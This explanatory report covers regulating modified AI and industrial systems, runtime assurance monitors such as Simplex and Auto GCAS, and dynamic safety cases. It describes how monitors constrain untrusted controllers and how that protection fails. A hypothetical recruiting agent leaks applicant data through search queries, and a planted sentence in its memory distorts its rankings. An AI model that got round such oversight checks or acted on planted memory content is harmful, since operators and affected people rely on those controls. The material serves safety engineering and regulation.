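Drug regulators can approve a range of manufacturing conditions in advance. The idea comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree on common standards. *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development*, in the European Medicines Agency's 2017 edition, says a company may propose such a range, called a "design space", for the regulator to assess and approve. Working within the design space does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a regulatory process.

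The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* includes an example in which a machine blends the ingredients of a drug. One version of the approval fixes the process at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes. Another has a design space of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and 15 to 25 minutes. With the design space, switching to 12 revolutions per minute for 24 minutes would not legally count as a change.

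Checking that a run is within the permitted limits takes seconds, because an operator only has to read a speed and a time. Gathering the evidence for those limits takes more work. Permitted runs turn the blender between 150 and 500 times, and the company has to show that the drug mixes properly throughout that range by combining planned experiments with what it already knows about the process. Q8 stresses the level of knowledge rather than the volume of data. For example, a thousand identical batches at 20 revolutions per minute would reveal little about how the drug mixes at 10.

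Under ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), known as Q12, a company identifies its "established conditions", the legally binding details necessary to assure the drug's quality. Changing one requires a submission to the regulator, but the company can change supportive information without telling the regulator. Q12 also recommends sorting changes by risk. The riskiest need prior approval, those of moderate or low risk need a notification before or after the change is made, and the company only records the rest, which inspectors may check later.

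Under a post-approval change management protocol, a company and its regulator agree in advance on the evidence that a future change will need and the type of submission it will require. EFPIA's *Reference Document on Post-Approval Change Management Protocols (PACMPs)* (2020), from the European drug industry's trade association, describes the protocol as a comprehensive plan for assessing the effect of one or more proposed changes. An FDA device plan goes further, since a maker that follows it makes no new submission.

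### An agent that gains a tool and a memory

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. When the vendor assessed it, the agent could open only the applications and kept nothing between batches. The vendor then adds a web search tool for looking up candidates and a long-term memory that stores the agent's notes on past applicants and on recruiters' decisions, without changing the model's weights. The original assessment did not mention either addition.

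Article 3(23) of the AI Act concerns changes to the whole system, so the vendor can't rely on the weights being the same. Schnurr lists external tools, extra data sources and agent scaffolding (the software around the model) among the changes that can alter a system's risks. The agent's purpose is still to rank applicants, so the need for a new assessment depends on whether the additions affect compliance, which they very probably do. The agent might mark down a candidate for something done by a stranger with the same name. With a memory, it may also rank one person differently depending on who applied last month, an effect that tests of the old version could not have measured. The vendor will therefore probably need a new assessment. If the employer made these additions instead, it would become the provider and have to do the assessment.

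Comparing the old and new models would not reveal any of this. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied ways to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one, such as comparing its capabilities or answers before and after the modification. Evaluators would find no difference in the recruiting agent's model if they tested it alone, so they would have to test the agent with its tool connected and its memory in use.

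The nuclear rule doesn't apply to recruiting software, but if the vendor's original assessment is treated as the safety report, the rule's criteria clearly call for prior approval of both web search and memory. An agent with web search can leak an applicant's personal details in a search query, which the old version had no way to do, so this is an accident of a different type. With a memory, a misleading sentence in one application can distort rankings for months, whereas before its effect ended with the batch, so this is a malfunction with a different result. Either would be enough to require approval, so the vendor would not have to estimate any probabilities, which would be hard because it has no long record of accidents from which to judge whether an increase is minimal.

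10 CFR 50.59 also covers tests and experiments outside the conditions in the safety report, so the vendor could not avoid the rule by calling web search a pilot. The AI Act is less clear. It exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, and Schnurr points out that a trial on some users of an existing product could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system.

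A design space for the agent would be much harder to write than one for a blender. Blender speeds have an order, so good results at 10 and 20 revolutions per minute, together with an understanding of mixing, are evidence about 12. A search tool and a payment tool don't fall on a comparable scale. The vendor could set a range for the number of notes in memory, but two memories of the same size can shift rankings in opposite directions. Since the vendor studied neither the tool nor the memory as a variable, adding them would take the agent outside the design space.

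Q12's approach to changes would suit the agent better. The vendor could designate the tool list and memory design as established conditions, and agree with the regulator on a protocol for adding read-only tools. It might then notify the regulator about a new job-title database but seek approval before letting the agent email candidates. Article 3(23) has no middle category for changes that require only notification, since a modification is either substantial or not.

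All three tests therefore point to a new review when the vendor installs the tool and the memory, unless the vendor had covered them in advance. The tests are much less helpful once the memory begins to fill, because the agent's rankings may then gradually shift without anyone at the vendor deciding to change anything.

The AI Act's exemption for learning systems might apply. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent whose notes affect its later rankings. The vendor could then determine in advance what the agent may store, for how long, and how much its notes may change a ranking. A narrower reading would count only changes to the model's parameters as learning, and the vendor would have to argue instead that it had foreseen the shifts in ranking. The broader reading seems to fit the recital's wording better, but neither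 article specifies how precisely a provider must describe what a memory will contain.

The nuclear rule works badly here whether or not stored notes count as modifications to the agent's procedures. If they do, the vendor may have to write evaluations for thousands of notes a day. If they don't, the agent can change a great deal without any evaluation. A design space could limit the size of the memory and how long notes last, but the contents would still need some other control.

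### Agents with no approved starting point

These tests also assume that the new version can be compared with an approved one, which a general-purpose agent may not have. Suppose a company gives all its staff an office assistant that nobody sold or assessed as a recruiting tool. Someone in human resources asks it to help fill a vacancy, and it collects and ranks the applications without being told to. No one has modified a high-risk system, because the assistant was never classified as one.

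Article 25(1)(c) of the Act covers a company that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the provider, with all the duties that follow. Schnurr argues that the provision is poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behavior, since no company deliberately chose the high-risk use. He leaves open whether the agent's maker or the company using it should be responsible, and asks the Commission to clarify this. The consultancy Management Solutions reports in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that the May draft guidelines discuss agentic systems, but as part of deciding which systems are high-risk.

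The Commission's harder choice is how strictly to treat routine additions. Schnurr warns that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and he wants it to exclude ordinary updates. The think tank that published his paper, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that reading, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. The "may affect" wording in Recital 128 favors a stricter reading. A vendor that adds a tool every week could then face a new assessment every week, but a lenient reading could let it turn a document reader into an agent that searches the web, writes to candidates and books interviews, through steps that are each too small to count.

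Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. He notes that this would raise companies' compliance costs. It would still cost less than reassessing every update, and it seems close to necessary for agents, because each new tool can be combined with all the existing ones.

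## How runtime assurance keeps an untrusted controller within safe limits

Change plans and modification rules determine which versions of a product may go into service, but an approved version can still take a dangerous action while it runs. Runtime assurance guards against this with a monitor and a backup controller. Engineers prove that the combination stays within its envelope of actions whatever the untrusted controller does.

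Engineers usually can't prove that the untrusted controller itself will stay within safe limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is expected once in a billion flight hours. No test program could fly a neural network for long enough to show that, and engineers can rarely verify a large network by analysis. A monitor that compares a speed with a distance is small enough to verify.

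### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a well-known paper in 2001. It pairs an untrusted controller, which performs well most of the time, with a backup controller that does little except keep the system safe. Many times a minute, or many times a second, the system goes through four steps:

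1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. The switch lets the command through if the backup could still keep the system safe from that predicted state. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.
4. The backup recovers, for example by braking or climbing, and the untrusted controller later gets control back.

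*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the monitor and switch together as a decision module. Engineers certify this module and the backup controller in advance, so the system should stay safe even if the untrusted controller has bugs or is an unverified machine-learning system.

Designers also have to decide when to end a recovery. If the untrusted controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same danger again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. This "chatter" wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a human operator's consent.

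### Safe states and recoverable states

The monitor has to check whether the system can stay safe, not only whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time.

Two sets of states capture the difference. The safe set A contains every state that respects the limit at this moment, which for the car means every state in which it has not hit the wall. The recoverable set R is a smaller set inside A. From any state in R, the backup can keep the system in R forever:

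if x(t₀) is in R, then x(t) is in R for every later time t.

Hobbs and colleagues call A the "constraint set" and R the "safe set", but other writers use these terms differently. R is the envelope that the monitor enforces. Its size depends on both the danger and the backup, so a car with better brakes has a larger R and can drive closer to the wall before the monitor intervenes.

Engineers can work out R before the system runs, which makes the check at runtime very quick. For a system with many interacting variables, this calculation is often impossible, or it gives a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to repeatedly simulate the backup from the current state while the system runs. Each simulation can stop once it reaches a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car being parked or an airplane circling in clear airspace. But long simulations are more sensitive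 to noise and to errors in the model.

Both methods depend on a model of how the system moves. Physics provides a good model for cars and aircraft, but there is no comparable model for monitoring a software agent.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is traveling at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The monitor cannot predict what the untrusted controller will do next, so it must allow for full acceleration until the next check.

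In that tenth of a second, the vehicle would travel 2.01 m and speed up to 20.2 m/s. Stopping from 20.2 m/s takes 20.2² / (2 × 5), or about 40.8 m. The backup must therefore take over once the gap falls to about 42.8 m. In general, with speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking b and check interval T, the required gap is

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

At any larger gap, the untrusted controller can issue any command until the next check. The calculation is the same whether the controller drives carefully or picks commands at random.

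The guarantee holds only if the vehicle can brake at least as hard as the monitor assumes. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² because the road is damp or the pads are worn, the vehicle needs about 53.0 m to stop. A monitor set for 5 m/s² would not intervene until the obstacle was 42.8 m away. In the worst case, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (20 miles per hour), even though every component worked as designed.

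### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either passes a command through unchanged or discards it. A control barrier function can instead change the command only as much as safety requires.

The function, h, measures how much room the system has left. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on the edge. For the vehicle, h can be the gap minus the distance needed to stop, which at 20 m/s is the gap minus 40 m. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

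dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. In words, the spare room may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the untrusted controller asked for.

The table shows the effect on the vehicle if α(h) is h per second. The figures are for a vehicle still traveling at 20 m/s at each gap, and they leave out the small allowance for the time between checks.

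| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A passenger would find this much more comfortable than full braking at 42.8 m. However, the filter begins to restrict the vehicle at 68 m, where a Simplex monitor would not yet intervene. Designers can adjust this tradeoff by changing α. Doubling it moves the first restriction to 54 m and makes the braking build up faster.

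The method works only if at least one available command always satisfies the inequality. This is easy to confirm for the vehicle, since full braking keeps h constant, but finding a suitable h is the main difficulty for a complicated machine.

The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own code on its small wheeled robots over the internet. Checking every program in advance would take its staff far too long, so a barrier-function filter adjusts the robots' commands to prevent collisions. In effect, the laboratory has approved an envelope of actions, and any program may run within it.

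### The F-16 system and its record

The best-known runtime assurance system in service keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in late 2014. Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

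In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system took over at about the third shout and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 such saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the system. The totals are probably out of date, because Lockheed Martin's page describes the system's arrival on the F-35 in June 2019 as still to come. The head of the company's Israeli division still cited 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской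 системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The US Air Force lost 24 lives in 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, according to a test squadron member quoted by DefenceTalk. That is nearly two deaths a year, so saving 13 pilots in roughly the system's first five years is a large effect. However, a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it is weaker evidence than a comparison of crash rates per flight hour before and after the system was introduced.

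AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. It won't prevent them all, partly because it is required not to act during landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two fatal F-16 crashes in the last two months of 2014, as the system was entering service. One of the pilots became disoriented on a landing approach, so it is uncertain whether the system would have saved him.

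Air forces are still adopting automatic ground collision avoidance. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), from the US Air Force, describes the system's expansion and upgrade on the F-16. The US Navy plans to begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week, and Israel will fit it to its F-16s soon. Taiwan is still waiting for the system. After one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, its military wrote to the US Air Force chief of staff asking for faster work on the installation, and the two sides have had new flight software to test since July, as 自由時報 (the Liberty Times) reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

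D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports the first flight of a US Air Force F-16 converted so that an AI system can fly it. A pilot can flip a switch to take back control from the AI. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the monitor, switch and backup. That may be sensible for a test flight, but nobody can prove that a person will notice every danger in time.

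### Black-Box Simplex: doing without a trusted backup

An ordinary Simplex system needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and for some machines no one knows how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are physical machines under computer control. The backup can then be a neural network that can make mistakes.

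The untrusted controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan. The decision module simulates the plan, checking that it breaks no limit and ends in a state from which the system can continue safely forever. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system follows the last plan that passed.

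The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. This proof relies on the checker and the model it uses for its simulations, rather than on the backup.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, 12 robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

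Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards one another. They set the minimum separation at 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress the rules of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analyzed encounters between two aircraft, so larger groups were a hard test.

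| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced an unprogrammed traffic pattern similar to a roundabout.

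The 15 aircraft cleared the limit by only six inches. That margin is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model of the aircraft is exactly right, but a real gust of wind would push an aircraft past the limit, though it would be very unlikely to cause a collision. Computing time is another constraint. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, and with a decision every two seconds it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead. Faster code or more processors would help. If the check were still too slow, the aircraft would remain safe but would keep flying old plans.

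### What engineers certify, and what they leave out

In a conventional Simplex system, the safety claim depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. It also depends on the assumptions that the physical model is accurate, the sensors are accurate within stated bounds, each check finishes on time, and the system starts in a recoverable state. In Black-Box Simplex, the claim doesn't depend on the backup, but it does depend on a safe initial plan.

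The safety proof does not depend on the untrusted controller, so a maker could in principle release a new version every day without repeating the proof. The proof does not cover how well the controller does its job, or any harm that the limits leave out. For example, a delivery robot that never hits anyone may still deliver parcels to the wrong address.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the untrusted controller. One reason is that a worse controller relies on its safety equipment more often. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in a million emergencies. If the untrusted controller causes an emergency every 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in a billion hours. If a new version causes one every 10 hours, the system fails a hundred times as often, even with the same safety equipment.

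Aviation has an industry standard for this kind of design, F3269, published by the standards body ASTM. The first edition, from 2017, covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is not limited to them. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which engineers establish that a function is safe before it runs. The untrusted function can be off-the-shelf software that was not developed to aerospace standards.

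The safety components, however, must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets for them, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. This level determines how rigorously they must be developed, and it normally rises with the harm a failure could do.

Learned components fit the standard well. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as the standard's "complex function". The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should prevent this from affecting safety.

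An ASTM standard does not bind an aviation authority. The 2017 edition advises applicants on what evidence to give the authority, which then makes its own decision. One co-author of a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasoning behind the revised standard was an FAA employee. This suggests some interest at the agency, but it is not evidence that the agency has approved any product.

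US and European authorities have so far been most open to models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes these from models that keep learning in operation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval but not learning in operation. Runtime assurance could in theory cover both kinds, but neither document certifies any system. In July 2026, ASTM published *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems*, which gives applicants a common vocabulary for early discussions with the certifying authority. The need for such a guide suggests that applicants and authorities are still working out how to describe these systems to each other.

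### How the protection can fail

Even a perfect monitor can fail if its sensor data is wrong. In the braking example, a vehicle with a real gap of 41 m can still stop if it brakes immediately. But if a sensor reports the gap as 50 m, the monitor lets the vehicle drive on, and by the next check it can no longer stop in time. Engineers watch for missing signals from each component and for readings outside a plausible range. These checks catch a dead sensor more easily than one that is wrong by a plausible amount, which usually takes a second, independent sensor to detect.

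Bad data can also make the backup dangerous. After a navigation failure, Auto GCAS could in principle roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so its requirements forbid it to act when a supporting system has failed. This is reasonable when a competent pilot is usually flying, but a driverless car would need to slow down or stop instead.

The problem is harder when a neural network interprets the sensor data, because it may misidentify an object with high confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that the network report its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when the conditions it relies on no longer hold. A monitor can then assume the worst position consistent with the report. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is accurate, so someone has to test it.

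The usual remedy for a wrong physical model, like the one in the braking example, is to replace the single prediction with a range. The monitor calculates every state that the system could reach given bounded errors in its sensors and its model, and intervenes if any of them is unrecoverable. This calculation can be fast; Mehmood and colleagues did it for seven robots in about two milliseconds.

The wider margin reduces performance. Designing for braking at 4 m/s² instead of 5 adds about 10 m to the required gap on every road, wet or dry. Allowing for ice at 2 m/s² raises the gap to 104 m, which would make the vehicle useless in a city. A designer might prefer to keep the vehicle off icy roads, but the guarantee then depends on someone enforcing that restriction.

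Sometimes no recoverable state is available. If a parked truck comes into view 30 m ahead of a vehicle traveling at 20 m/s, the vehicle can't stop in time, whatever the monitor does. Engineers can prevent some of these cases by treating everything beyond the sensors' view as a possible obstacle. With a clear view of only 30 m, the vehicle would then have to stay below about 16.6 m/s. This doesn't prevent every case, since a person may step out from between parked cars. For unavoidable collisions, researchers have developed controllers that minimize the damage.

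Two limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, with no maneuver that avoids both. Some designs deal with the more critical danger first and accept the other violation. An integrated design searches for a maneuver that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

Phan and colleagues found a related problem in a small rover whose planner and navigator each had a backup. When the battery ran low, the planner's backup sent the rover back to a charging station. The navigator's ordinary controller might use too much energy on the way, so the two components had to switch to their backups together, a requirement that certifying each one separately would not have revealed.

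**Needless interventions** can cause operators to switch off the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

In 1995, researchers set out to define interference by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided the system should wait until it had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an intervention is unlikely to be a nuisance. Pilots can also reduce the safety margin for low-level flying, or turn the system off. These choices give up some protection so that pilots will leave the system on. An elevator door should favor protection instead, because reopening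 unnecessarily delays people by a few seconds, while closing on someone can injure them.

The last failure is **safety without useful performance**. A monitor that rejects every command is safe if the system starts at rest. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the untrusted controller keeps full control when every command it proposes is recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Few real systems will meet these conditions all the time, so engineers also measure how often the monitor intervenes, how much it changes commands, and how much freedom it leaves the untrusted controller.

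Phan and colleagues also make usefulness one of the limits. Their architecture guarantees that one version of their rover visits all its destinations within a set time. A backup that only parks the rover could not guarantee this, so the trusted backup controller must be able to finish the trip. A backup becomes harder to verify as it has to do more.

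## How a safety case justifies the limits of an approval

A monitor can keep a vehicle below a speed limit even if nobody has shown that the limit is low enough to be safe. The reasons for the limit belong in the safety case, which the maker writes and an authority or another reviewer examines. The approval should cover only what the safety case justifies.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023), military project teams must maintain a safety case throughout a product's life.

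*Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. The claims state which harms the writers considered and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence is the results of tests, analyses and reviews. The argument explains why that evidence justifies believing the claims.

Conventional standards mostly specify the evidence without stating what it is supposed to show. In Rushby's example, developers of the most critical aircraft software must run demanding tests on the logic of their code. It is unclear whether passing is supposed to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the code does nothing unintended. A developer with a new kind of system therefore can't tell what a substitute test would have to show.

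Every argument also depends on assumptions. Rushby suggests writing them out as the conditions of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the system S provably meets the requirement R. If any of them is false, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the real system.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, a collision on the test track would disprove the claim that the vehicle always stops in time. Others only remove the support for a claim. If the testers used a lighter vehicle than the one on sale, the heavier one may still stop in time, but the tests haven't shown that it does.

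### A small case for one envelope

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route at up to 6 m/s (13 miles per hour). The shuttle takes half a second to detect a person and start braking, then slows at 4 m/s². The top claim of its safety case, supported by three other claims, is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for people on and near the route.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
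|---|---|---|
| **The limit suffices.** At 6 m/s or less, the shuttle can stop for anyone who steps in front of it. | Brake tests and a calculated stopping distance of 7.5 m | Nobody can come into view less than 10 m ahead |
| **The limit is enforced.** A monitor keeps the shuttle at or below 6 m/s. | Verification of the monitor's code, and track tests | The wheel sensor reports the true speed |
| **Departures are caught.** If the shuttle goes faster anyway, it stops and alerts an operator. | Tests in which engineers deliberately disable the monitor | A satellite receiver measures speed independently |

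Suppose the town now allows parking along one side of the route, so that a child can step out from between two cars 5 m ahead. The shuttle travels 3 m before the brakes act and has only 2 m left to slow down, so it hits the child at about 4.5 m/s (10 miles per hour). The claim that the limit suffices is now false, but the other two claims still hold. The monitor works, but the operator gets no alert because the shuttle never left its envelope.

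Engineers could fix this by lowering the limit to 4.6 m/s on that stretch, because the shuttle could then stop in just under 5 m. More tests of the monitor would not fix it. Most of the evidence for the monitor would still apply after the change, but engineers would have to check that the monitor switches to the lower limit in the right place.

A different change would make the enforcement claim false. If a mechanic fits tires 5% larger, the wheels turn fewer times per meter, and the shuttle travels at 6.3 m/s when the wheel sensor reports 6. No one is in immediate danger, since the stopping distance of 8.1 m is still under 10 m, and the satellite receiver can reveal the error. But if the designers had used the wheel sensor for enforcement and detection, both would have failed together, even though the argument lists them as separate branches.

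The three claims also don't cover the risk that braking hard enough to save a pedestrian will throw a standing passenger to the floor. This risk is a defeater for the top claim, and the town would have to answer it, for example by requiring everyone to sit.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Rushby proposes moving part of certification to runtime by having software monitor the assumptions in the safety argument. When an assumption fails, the response could range from a log entry to an immediate recovery, because a false assumption does not always matter at that moment. He would still keep assurance before deployment, because he thinks conventional methods already prevent most accidents in anticipated conditions. He thinks runtime checks are most useful in unanticipated ones.

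Rushby describes three airliner incidents that show the importance of choosing what to monitor and how to respond. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both computers that controlled the fuel pumps had known faults, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. A monitor could have checked a condition for the whole aircraft, such as whether the pumps had run in the past hour. Checking each computer against its own requirements would not have helped, because those requirements were flawed.

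Six months later, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, moved wildly when a motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The unit's software assumed that at most one would be faulty. The system could not monitor that assumption directly because it had no reliable way to tell which components were faulty. Rushby's fallback is to record how the software behaves in tests and raise an alarm when its behavior in service departs from that record. The alarm may be false, because the software may just have met a harmless situation that nobody tested.

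In 1997, an exit response endangered an Airbus A300. The aircraft's display software treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it.

A system can also produce the evidence for its safety case at runtime. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an underwater vehicle that changes its own configuration. The engineers write the argument in advance and leave blanks in it. When the vehicle selects a configuration, its software verifies that the configuration meets three requirements and fills in the blanks with the results. An authority could approve the argument and the verification method without seeing every configuration, much as the FDA approves a change plan without seeing every version.

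### Updating the case from live data

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases that change with experience. The usual method is to attach live measurements to individual claims. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls these safety performance indicators. Each one compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the attached claim no longer holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence detections, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

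Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through an update with illustrative figures. A neural network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centerline of a runway. One of several protections against running off the side is to disconnect the network when its estimates go wrong. The update has six steps:

1. **Set the baseline.** The protection worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Combined with the other protections, this gives a probability of about 1.6 in 100,000 that the aircraft runs off the side, which is the approved level of risk.
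2. **Attach an indicator.** The threshold is two failures of the protection in ten taxiing operations.
3. **Collect data in service.** To clear the runway faster, operators let the network stay connected for longer. The protection now fails four times in ten.
4. **Recalculate the claim.** Tests and operations together give 30 successes out of 42, or 71%. The data also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%.
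5. **Carry the change up to the top claim.** The probability of running off the side rises to 2.4 in 100,000, about one and a half times the baseline but still in the same risk category.
6. **Respond.** The operator restores the protection, justifies the change in a revised case, or stops.

If operators then also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000. That is 15 times the baseline and no longer acceptable, even though there may have been no accidents. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift", in which each relaxation seems harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet.

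Step 4 probably understates the problem. The 32 tests evaluated the stricter protection, which the operators no longer use. In the ten operations since the change, the protection worked only 60% of the time, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

A large body of old evidence can hide a sudden decline in the same way. Herd and Heinemann describe a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. If it then missed ten cones in a row, adding them to the total would lower the rate only to 95.3%. Herd and Heinemann therefore cut confidence in a claim as soon as its indicator crosses the threshold, and rebuild it gradually while there are no violations. This gives a faster warning, but they accept that the result is no longer a standard statistical estimate.

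The sixth step has had less attention. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) criticizes the early research for not explaining how to respond to a violation, and Denney and Pai leave much of the response to future work. Revising the case can also be laborious. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change requires many others.

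Another question is who may revise the argument. On the traditional view, summarized in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), an argument that needs updating after approval was invalid from the start. A regulator could meet this concern by approving the claims, thresholds and method of calculation, and letting the maker update only the data. The maker would then have to return for review before raising a threshold.

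### What authorities approve in a driverless vehicle

For driverless vehicles, the envelope is largely the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow. The maker chooses the domain and has to support its safety claims throughout it. A narrow domain makes it easier to argue that the limits suffice, but the vehicle will also leave it more often, so it has to be better at detecting changes such as the start of snow and at stopping safely.

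On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and countries still have to write the regulation into their own law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China, which are not party to the 1958 agreement, voted for the 1998 version.

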